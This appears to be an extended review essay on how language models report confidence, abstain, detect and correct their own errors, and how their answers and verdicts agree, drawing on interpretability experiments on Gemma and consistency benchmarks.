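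In four models without reasoning training, confidence labels predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence labels and 0.02 for token probability. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for verbal confidence, including on very hard questions that they answered in their own words.

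Kumaran acknowledges that this difference could arise even if verbal confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model makes a rough estimate and gives the answer whenever that estimate is high enough, the estimate will predict the choice very well but, because it is rough, will predict correctness less well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. He concludes that verbal confidence is better understood as a report of the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

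That reading resembles Newman's argument that assent can vary while the evidence stays the same. Lonergan also treated judgment as a commitment, but he would call a commitment that varies independently of correctness rash. A less philosophical explanation is that a model might regularly overestimate its knowledge of certain subjects, and the same mistaken estimate could raise both its stated confidence and its willingness to answer. This would look like readiness to commit even though the model was still estimating correctness, only inaccurately.

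### When errors become more costly

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group at the University of Southern California, reached a much less favourable conclusion about whether models act on confidence. It used the same kind of scoring rule as Kalai and colleagues, in which abstaining earns nothing, and varied the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty is 1, about 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

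The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was only 51%. Yet with penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain was the right one given its stated confidence just 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

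Wang and colleagues then applied a simple rule that withheld any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. All ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam scored better this way. The researchers take this as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. The improvement is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it could come from answering less often, without any skill at choosing which answers to withhold. Every model still scored below zero, and withholding every answer would have scored zero.

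The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models a threshold or encouraged them to be careful, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty and let the models work out the threshold. Even with a stated threshold, Gemma needed a carefully chosen prompt, and Llama rarely abstained when free to do so. A model's confidence can evidently affect what it does, but the effect depends heavily on how the request is worded. Someone who recognised that an answer lacked sufficient grounds would have a reason to withhold it under either wording, especially when the penalty for a mistake was a hundred times the reward for a right answer.

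## The internal evaluation of an answer just given

A model's stated confidence doesn't show when the model computed it. A model that has answered "Sydney" might assess that answer only when someone asks for a rating, or it might already have done so by the end of the word. Two 2026 studies led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to find out which happens. One traces where the model's stated confidence comes from, and the other tests whether the same internal activity helps the model catch its own mistakes.

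### When the model computes its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, by Kumaran and colleagues, compares two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence in an answer. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes it when it has to write a rating, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model computes it as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it later to write the rating.

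The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence labels and the text "Confidence:". Gemma wrote its rating right after the colon. Gemma's computation at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the text. The researchers therefore intervened at the line break, at the final colon and, as a control, at the position right after the line break.

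They first steered Gemma along a direction that ran from 25 answers it had rated "No chance" to 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All fifty answers were right, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, and at the control position it had no effect. If Gemma computed its confidence only at the colon, there should have been no confidence signal to steer at the line break.

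Kumaran and colleagues used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to produce a rating. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest label, and then restored the original activation at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control position recovered none, so the recovery doesn't come from repairing just any nearby position. They attribute the remaining loss to the damage still spreading through every other position.

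Ablating the line break, which means replacing its activation with an uninformative average, partly disrupted Gemma's ratings. This suggests that Gemma uses the information there and that a probe would not merely be reading an unused copy of it.

When the researchers swapped line-break activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, each rating moved towards that of the answer the activation came from. Swaps between two answers of similar confidence introduced just as much foreign content without producing these shifts. The shifts therefore can't be explained by the line break holding only the content of a particular answer, from which Gemma could compute its confidence later. The line break could still hold something more general, such as how familiar the names in the question are, which a later position could turn into a rating.

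In the last set of experiments, the researchers blocked attention between positions, using a shorter prompt in which Gemma rated its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit about 10% of the time, no more than blocking it from the colon to the control position. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of the digits. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect in earlier layers. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, and Gemma doesn't appear to reread the answer when it writes its rating. With the full list of ten labels, however, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that in this case the information travels through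 the hundred or more tokens in between.

The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and largely held when Gemma answered mathematical and multiple-choice questions. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but ablation had no effect. Information about confidence had built up along the chain of thought, so the model could probably get it from elsewhere.

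### What the stored signal adds to token probability

The stored signal is evidence of a separate evaluation only if it contains more than the answer's token probability. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six measures of the answer's log-probabilities, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, these measures accounted for 10% of the variance in the ratings, and activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%.

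The researchers also intervened at the last position before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation there did not change its stated confidence rating. If Gemma took the rating directly from the state that selected the answer, changing that state should have changed the rating.

That position does contain some relevant information, since a probe there accounted for about 20% of the variance in the trivia ratings. In the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, activations just before the answer accounted for up to 39% of the variance in verbal confidence, and adding them to token probability explained a further 27 percentage points. Gemma saw four options before it answered in those experiments, so it may have evaluated them before choosing one, which makes evaluation and selection much harder to separate.

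More importantly, the extra 38% is variance in confidence, and confidence can vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability did. Whatever else goes into the ratings could be evidence about the answer or a habit of sounding sure about some topics.

### Catching mistakes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* is a more direct test, because it compares the model's verdicts with the facts. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions with greedy decoding, without any reasoning, and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer and asked it to reply "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it now believed the correct answer was.

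Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. Gemma's d′ of 1.67 comes from this study, in which the model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The verdicts also contain information that the average log-probability lacks. Log-probability alone predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding whether the answer was right raised this to 0.77. So the verdict would help someone who already knew the log-probability to tell whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers, log-probability could not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74).

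A probe on the line-break activations did much better still, predicting which errors Gemma would reject with an AUROC of 0.96 before the model had reached the request for a verdict. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated much more strongly with how far Gemma favoured "Y" over "N" in its verdict (0.91) than with whether the answer was right (0.46).

Patching gave clearer results than it had for confidence. On a set of 1,000 questions, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, but ablating the line break alone did not impair error detection. Ablating the answer's last token in the early and middle layers abolished error detection. At layer 27, ablating the last token alone left a d′ of 0.82, while ablating both positions left 0.31. The two positions seem to hold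 overlapping copies of the signal. But the last token also holds the answer itself, so ablating it could remove either the evaluation or the answer being evaluated.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's activations could be used to predict which errors it can fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence, log-probabilities and verdict strength could not predict which new answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.475 when combined. The probe predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614.

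It did better, with an AUROC of 0.86, on another task, where Gemma had to classify one sentence as following from a second, contradicting it or being neutral. But the researchers analysed only cases where the right label or Gemma's first answer left few alternatives to search, whereas a trivia question has countless wrong answers. The modest trivia result is therefore the better guide to whether the model has any information about what the right answer might be.

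### Second attempts and the earlier failure to self-correct

An influential earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve a problem, review their solution and then answer again, with no outside information about whether they had been right. Accuracy fell in every model on both of the larger tests, which covered school mathematics and common sense:

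| Model | Mathematics, first answer | After two reviews | Common sense, first answer | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to mathematical problems, it kept about three quarters of them. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Earlier researchers had reported gains from this kind of review, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because it never revised a right answer. Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

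The wording of the review prompt explains some of the drop in accuracy. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. A request to find problems implies that there are some, and a model that continues text may report problems whether or not it has found any.

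These models date from 2023, and later ones do better. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when errors were inserted into their chains of thought, a range of open models often corrected them as they continued, including models without special training in long reasoning. But the difference between Huang's results and Kumaran's may come as much from the set-up as from the models. In mathematics, a first answer already includes worked steps, whereas Kumaran and colleagues prohibited reasoning in Gemma's first answers, and its second answers often contained it.

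Gemma's gain of 3.7 points may therefore come partly from being allowed to reason. Huang and colleagues had warned that some reported gains from self-correction disappeared once the first prompt was as good as the second. They also found that extra attempts help without any review. A majority vote over nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics from 76.7% to 88.2%. The missing comparison for Gemma is a second attempt with reasoning allowed but no verdict in between.

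Kumaran's figures suggest that Gemma's verdicts on its answers only partly explain its corrections. Gemma changed nearly all of the wrong answers it had rejected (about 530), but it also changed about 330 wrong answers it had just judged correct, and these changes produced the right answer about as often. More than a third of the errors it fixed were therefore in answers it had judged correct.

That leaves between 150 and 180 questions on which Gemma gave a wrong answer, rejected it and then gave the right one. These cases come closest to a model rejecting "Sydney" in favour of "Canberra". A system with only its answer probabilities could not do this if its first answer was a single token chosen greedily. The cases would be stronger evidence if Gemma had named the better answer without reasoning first.

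In step-by-step reasoning, noticing an error seems to be harder for models than repairing it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models state their confidence after each step. When they made their first mistake, their stated confidence stayed between 95.1% and 99.9%. It dropped by ten points or more on fewer than 9% of errors in Llama and fewer than 1.6% in the other three models. Yet when Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at the faulty step, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the inserted confidence was 95%.

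A model may respond internally to an error even when its stated confidence stays flat. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe could detect when a model was computing from corrupted input, although the model's stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final output looked plausible.

### The tendency to endorse one's own answers

Gemma's bias towards "Y" was weaker for answers that it had not written. On 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one and called it "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors on these questions, compared with 31% of plausible substitutes, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of answers from an unrelated subject. This difference need not mean that Gemma favours its own answers, since its errors are the wrong answers it rates as most plausible and should therefore be the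 hardest for it to reject.

To test whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer is its own, a researcher has to keep the answer the same. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question and one of its options, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. On average, the difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", 18 by a stated percentage and 27 by a choice among seven phrases. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but under two in Llama 3.1 70B.

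Some extra confidence in one's own answer can be reasonable, since in Fleming and Daw's model the answer is itself evidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted every option in turn, including those the model would not have chosen. Only the text's position in the conversation marked an answer as the model's own, and that position has no bearing on whether the answer is true. In Lonergan's terms, the models' confidence changed although no condition of the claim had changed.

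The researchers also found that the models were better calibrated when answers were presented as the user's. But three of every four inserted answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved their calibration.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that some of the excess confidence comes from a small set of internal components. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions the models had answered wrongly with high confidence. The researchers replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and traced which components changed the confidence rating. The components that pushed the ratings up were mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated about three quarters of the models' preference for high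 ratings.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the model having given an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is right. Their main search favoured that result because it used only errors for which the right answer had lowered the model's confidence, but separate tests with other substituted answers supported the same conclusion. The finding is compatible with a stored evaluation in Gemma, because a model could evaluate its answer at the line break and then distort the result when converting it to a number.

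### Earlier truth probes

Researchers had been reading truth from activations for several years before these studies. In 2023, as Kumaran and colleagues recount, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that told true statements from false ones with 60 to 80% accuracy, better than methods that used output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues later found that the signal was concentrated in the answer's tokens, and that a model could encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one. Critics replied that these classifiers, or probes, might be detecting something simpler. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that a probe should have to predict correctness better than an outsider could from the answer's text and the difficulty of the task. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a cue learned from answers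 given without a reference passage may not work when the prompt includes one. A probe for correctness may also be detecting the model's opinion instead, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) labels each answer both for whether it is right and for whether the model confidently calls it right. A readable signal may also have no effect on what the model says, and *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls the one it studied "diagnostic, not causal". The interventions on Gemma go beyond this earlier work by showing that changing the signal changes the model's output.

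### Whether the evaluation is a second signal

Kumaran and colleagues describe their error-detection results as "ruling out a first-order account", but they tested a rather weak version of that account. Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce one exact wording. If Gemma splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", each wording may look uncertain even though nearly all the probability goes to the same man. The six measures in the confidence study also describe only the answer Gemma gave, not how close in probability the runner-up was.

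A better rival would be output consistency, measured by how often sampled answers, or answers to paraphrased questions, agree in meaning with the answer under review. Neither study tested this. In the error study, the researchers sampled twenty fresh answers to each question but counted how many were right. That count matches the number that agree with the answer under review when that answer is right, but the two can differ widely when it is wrong. If Gemma was asked for Australia's capital and said "Sydney" in 17 samples and "Canberra" in three, 15% of the samples would be right and 85% would agree with "Sydney". Errors are the cases that matter here, and the researchers could have measured agreement on them using the samples they already had.

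The probe predicted whether Gemma would change its answer, and whether the second answer would be right, better than a baseline that included the share of sampled answers that were right. The researchers infer that the signal is independent of how well the model knows the subject, because the direction for the verdict was almost perpendicular to the direction for that share (a cosine of 0.007). The angle is weak evidence of independence, because their verdict probes for trivia and for the sentence task were also close to perpendicular (a cosine of 0.13), yet the probe from the sentence task predicted trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93.

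The stored signal may partly reflect how consistent the model's outputs are. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) found that a model's activations reveal how much its sampled answers would differ in meaning, even before it has written anything. But activations probably contain other information too. On financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that a probe's ranking of answers correlated only loosely (0.28 to 0.48) with a ranking based on agreement among eight samples. On one set of questions, where at least six of the eight samples agreed, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 to 0.13 higher than the best single output-based measure's. So activations can hold information about correctness that agreement misses, though a probe trained on right and wrong answers may find patterns that the model never uses.

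Even if the stored signal goes beyond output consistency, it is produced by the same weights as the answer, one position later. Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference between giving an answer and evaluating it to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The comparison is apt in one respect, because at the line break the model can use the complete answer, which it could not do when it began to write. "Sydney" may therefore bring up facts about Sydney that played no part in choosing it. But a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly will affect both the answer and its evaluation.

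The experiments also do not distinguish a separate evaluator from a single process that continues after the answer, which Fleming and Daw treat as an intermediate case. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues more cautiously say that their results fit a second-order account but do not uniquely establish it. The same is true of the later results. Gemma continues to process its answer after completing it, and this processing affects its verdicts, but the evidence for a distinct source of information is still incomplete.

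Both studies also come from the same group, at the company that develops Gemma, and they share methods and trivia questions. The same group ran the replications in Qwen and Magistral. Independent support is indirect so far. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that token likelihood and stated confidence can diverge during a conversation. In 172 of 200 cases with Qwen2.5-7B, likelihood rose after one kind of follow-up message but stated confidence did not. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that calibration and stated confidence lie along perpendicular directions in a model's activations. Both findings are consistent with a second signal, but also with stated confidence that poorly reflects the first.

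### An evaluation that nobody asked for

For Lonergan, a judgment answers the question "Is it so?". In Gemma, most of what determines the verdict is already present before that question is asked.

The model did have some warning, since the prompt in the confidence study began by announcing a question and an answer that the model had previously provided, and the prompt in the error study put the words "Your answer" before the answer. The researchers also recorded the activations while Gemma was reading its answers back, whereas its instructions when it first wrote them had already asked for a confidence rating. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer back recreates the state in which the model wrote it, but that is true only if all the earlier text is the same, and here it was not. The experiments therefore show that Gemma evaluates an answer labelled as its own before anyone requests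 a verdict, but they don't quite show that it does so whenever it answers.

A defender of Lonergan could treat the stored signal as the counterpart of grasping whether the evidence is sufficient, and the "Y" or "N" as the judgment that rests on it. Lonergan doesn't require anyone to put the question into words, so the missing request doesn't rule this out. But something in the model would have to serve as the question. Researchers could look for it by placing the same wrong answer in a quiz, in a joke and in a list of common mistakes. If the stored signal were identical in all three, it would look more like the automatic checking that Richter and colleagues found in people who were only judging spelling.

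Ordinary prediction may also explain why the model evaluates answers unprompted. In human writing, a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to precede a correction or a change of mind, so information about whether an answer is right helps a model predict what comes next. The model could still be evaluating its answer, but it would do so as part of continuing the text, without a separate step of asking whether the answer is right.

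The verdict itself then plays a rather small role, and if anything in the model corresponds to a judgment, the written "Y" is a poor candidate for it. In the error study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma went on to change about 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. The activations at the line break predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the model's outward signals. In those cases, Gemma's next answer fit the earlier evaluation better than it fit the "Y" Gemma had just written.

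## When a model's answers and its verdicts disagree

Gemma sometimes endorsed an answer and then changed it, and other models contradict themselves more plainly. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. When a model rejects its own answer, exactly one of the two responses is wrong, and in this case it was the verdict. If ChatGPT had answered 16 and then replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 16, the verdict would have been correct.

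When a model's answer conflicts with its verdict on that answer, the two don't necessarily come from different processes. The model may contradict itself because the second question used different words, and some conflicts are only apparent.

### Measuring consistency

The ChatGPT example comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). By the simplest definition, a model is consistent if it accepts as validator the answer it gave as generator.

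If consistency is measured by how often a model accepts its own answers, a model that always says "correct" is perfectly consistent. Accurate verdicts can also lower a model's score. In the error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted about 91% of its answers, although only 75.5% were right. With flawless verdicts, it would have accepted only that 75.5% and been rated less consistent.

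Li and colleagues therefore added a random element. For a sum such as 89,541 − 9,374, the model writes one correct answer and one deliberately incorrect answer. It then judges whether one of the two, picked at random, is correct. It is consistent if it accepts an answer it offered as correct or rejects one it offered as incorrect. A model that always says "correct" therefore scores about 50%. In other tasks, the model chooses between two texts shown in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, GPT-3.5 79% and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia but only 62% on puzzles that required it to change one number in an equation.

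The researchers then trained Alpaca only on cases where its answer and verdict had agreed, without using any information about which answers were right. Repeating this raised its consistency to over 90%. On trivia, consistency rose from 80% to 96%, but accuracy rose only from 66% to 68% for its answers and from 65% to 70% for its verdicts. The trained model almost always judged the answers it had offered as correct to be correct, even though about a third of them did not match the reference.

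Newer models still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the question it wrote. Models often failed to choose "none of the above". Random variation between runs doesn't fully explain these failures, because when the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of 92% of runs agreed with the most common result for that test.

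Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had identified. They tested only ten models, so this is weak evidence about models in general, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which topics led to mistakes. Their consistency measure may also partly reflect a tendency to say "yes", which they acknowledge they did not fully separate from consistency. Still, a model can be consistent and wrong if it applies the same mistaken idea when answering and when judging.

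### Comparing scores for every candidate answer

These measures only cover answers that the model actually writes. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, instead compare how the generator and the validator score a whole range of candidate answers, right and wrong. Both scores are log-odds:

generator score = log [p(answer) / (1 − p(answer))]

validator score = log [p(Yes) / p(No)]

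When Gemma 2 2B had to complete "Olives are a kind of", its most probable next word was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked if olives are fruit. To measure this kind of disagreement, researchers take the probability a model gives to the first token of an answer when generating it, and test how strongly that correlates with the model's score for the same answer when judging it.

Gemma's two scores had a correlation of 0.76 across many questions about categories. Much of that correlation arises because both scores were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among right answers alone, the correlation was 0.55. On trivia, where the test included only right answers, it was 0.19.

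RankAlign is a training method that makes the validator rank candidates in the same order as the generator. It takes two candidates, A and B, where the generator gives A the higher probability, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log p(Yes | A) − log p(Yes | B)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as "Yes" becomes more likely for A than for B. The method raised the correlation by 0.32 on average, and to 0.94 on category questions.

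The training also made the validator worse on some measures. On trivia, Gemma's correlation rose to 0.57, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. On category questions, the validator's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.935. Some loss is to be expected, because the training pushes the validator to match the generator's order even where the validator was right and the generator wrong. If the two orders matched perfectly, the verdicts could never favour a better answer over the one the model gave.

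### Why a low probability is not a denial

Suppose someone asks for a prime number below 20. There are eight right answers: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. A perfect generator that is equally likely to produce any of them gives 7 a probability of 1/8. A perfect validator, asked whether 7 is a right answer, gives "yes" a probability of 1. These probabilities do not conflict, because the generator's probabilities for the eight answers must add up to 1, whereas the validator judges each answer separately.

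A model asked to name a prime may give "7" a low probability, yet give "yes" a high probability when asked whether 7 is prime. Both probabilities could come from a single list of primes, so the gap between them is not evidence of a second act of judgment. They are also consistent with each other, since a low probability of answering "7" is not a denial that 7 is prime. The model's answers and verdicts would conflict if it often answered "9" and then denied that 9 is prime.

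Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, make the same point with noble gases. Helium and oganesson are both right answers, but no one would expect a model to name them equally often. The researchers derive how the two probabilities should relate in an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong:

p(yes) / (1 − p(yes)) = [p(answer when asked for a right one) / p(answer when asked for a wrong one)] × r

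The ratio r adjusts for how much competition an answer faces. It is the average probability of choosing the answer if it is wrong, divided by the average probability of choosing it if it is right.

Suppose an agent is certain whether each whole number from 1 to 19 is prime, except for 17, which it thinks is prime with a probability of 0.95. It is equally likely to give any answer it believes fits the request.

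1. Asked for a prime, it says "17" with a probability of 0.95 × 1/8, or about 0.119.
2. Asked for a number that isn't prime, it says "17" only if 17 is not prime. There would then be twelve such numbers, so the probability is 0.05 × 1/12, or about 0.0042.
3. The first probability is 28.5 times the second.
4. The ratio r is 1/12 divided by 1/8, or 2/3.
5. The odds of "yes" are 28.5 × 2/3, or 19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95.

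An agent that says "17" only 12% of the time can therefore be 95% sure that 17 is right. Researchers cannot measure r in a real model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume it is about 1, which in this example would give 97% instead of 95%. The assumption has little effect when they compare candidate answers to a single question, because a constant r shifts every score equally and leaves the correlation unchanged.

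The corrected score subtracts the log-probability the model gives an answer when asked for a wrong one. A second version, which takes less compute, subtracts the log-probability of the same text with no question. Without extra training, the second version raised the correlation between Gemma 2 9B's two scores on following instructions from 0.16 to 0.44. For one request, to write an email with at least ten placeholders, the correlation rose from −0.24 to 0.64. Much of the apparent disagreement arose because some replies were more common kinds of text. On programming tasks with Gemma 4 31B, however, the second version lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the first raised it to 0.39.

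RankAlign also tests the reverse of its main method, training models to make the corrected generator follow the validator. On programming, this produced a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, and verdicts became more accurate. The tests used fixed sets of candidates, so they do not show that the model's own first answers improved.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

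A model is consistent if its answers and verdicts agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. It has a generation-verification gap if it verifies answers more accurately than it generates them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in computation, factual knowledge and taste, where a model may recognise good writing that it cannot produce.

Checking an answer often takes fewer computational steps than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning in similar terms, saying that a model has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion to generate a proof, but only has to check that each step is valid to verify one. Many problems with easily checked solutions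 have no known quick method for solving them, but nobody has proved that any of these problems must be hard to solve, which is the open question of P versus NP.

Learning to check answers may also require less than learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to score right answers above wrong ones while its probability of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny probability can stay tiny. The experiments used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start.

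For facts, the difference resembles that between recall and recognition, a comparison Kumaran and colleagues also used. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports extreme cases in which a model did not produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts but still ranked it above every wrong candidate. That ranking can't have come from the probabilities used to generate answers, because the right answer would then have been the most likely one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds a related gap between judging a candidate and listing every acceptable answer, just as a person might recognise each of eight primes but leave one out when listing them.

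### How the gap depends on training

To study factual gaps, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that models could not have seen in earlier training. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact, trained eight open models on them, and tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right one and reject a wrong one.

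All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

A separate judging process could explain these results, but so could a single set of probabilities. Suppose a partly trained model gives the right cure a probability of 0.01, twenty wrong names 0.03 each, and a thousand other wrong names 0.00039 each. It will never name the right cure if it always picks the most probable name. But a cut-off at 0.005, like the one in the proof by Kalai and colleagues, would accept the right cure and reject 98% of the wrong ones. The model's verdicts would then be much better than its answers, even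 though both came from the same probabilities. The cut-off would wrongly accept the model's own answer, however, because that is one of the twenty names with a probability of 0.03. So good verdicts on wrong answers chosen by a researcher are much weaker evidence of separate judgment than good verdicts on the model's own errors.

The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models switched to generating the new answer but still accepted the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. A single set of probabilities could also produce this state, if the new answer has a probability of 0.90, the old one 0.05 and everything else almost nothing. Accepting both answers is not always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures.

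The researchers tested leading models of early 2026 on three kinds of public record from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. They expected the models to have seen the share index most often in training and the lottery numbers least. The results fell into three regimes. Models with too little exposure to a fact could neither generate nor verify it, those with more could verify but not generate it, and those with enough could do both. Models reached the last regime earlier for the share index than for basketball, and never fully reached it for the lottery.

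On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one. If the two verdicts are independent, the model has a 70% chance (0.80 × 0.88) of accepting Alice's score and rejecting Bob's. It has a 2.4% chance of accepting Bob's and rejecting Alice's, a 9.6% chance of accepting both, and a 17.6% chance of rejecting both.

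Averages over all three kinds of record show why the size of the gap can mislead. The gap here is the average of the two verification columns minus the first column, in percentage points:

| Model | Right answers generated | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39 |
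| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 31 |

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap between verification and generation accuracy, but also the least accurate verdicts. It scored zero on generation and verified less accurately than a coin flip. Guessing the verdicts would have produced an even larger gap, so using the gap as evidence of judgment requires first subtracting what guessing would achieve.

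Nano's score of zero partly reflects caution, because it declined to answer most questions about the less familiar records. Yet none of the six models declined to give a verdict, so they all failed the test of withholding one when they lacked sufficient grounds. Longer reasoning did not help GPT 5.4 generate more right answers. When judging answers, it accepted more right ones (90%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%), which looks more like being readier to say "yes" than checking better.

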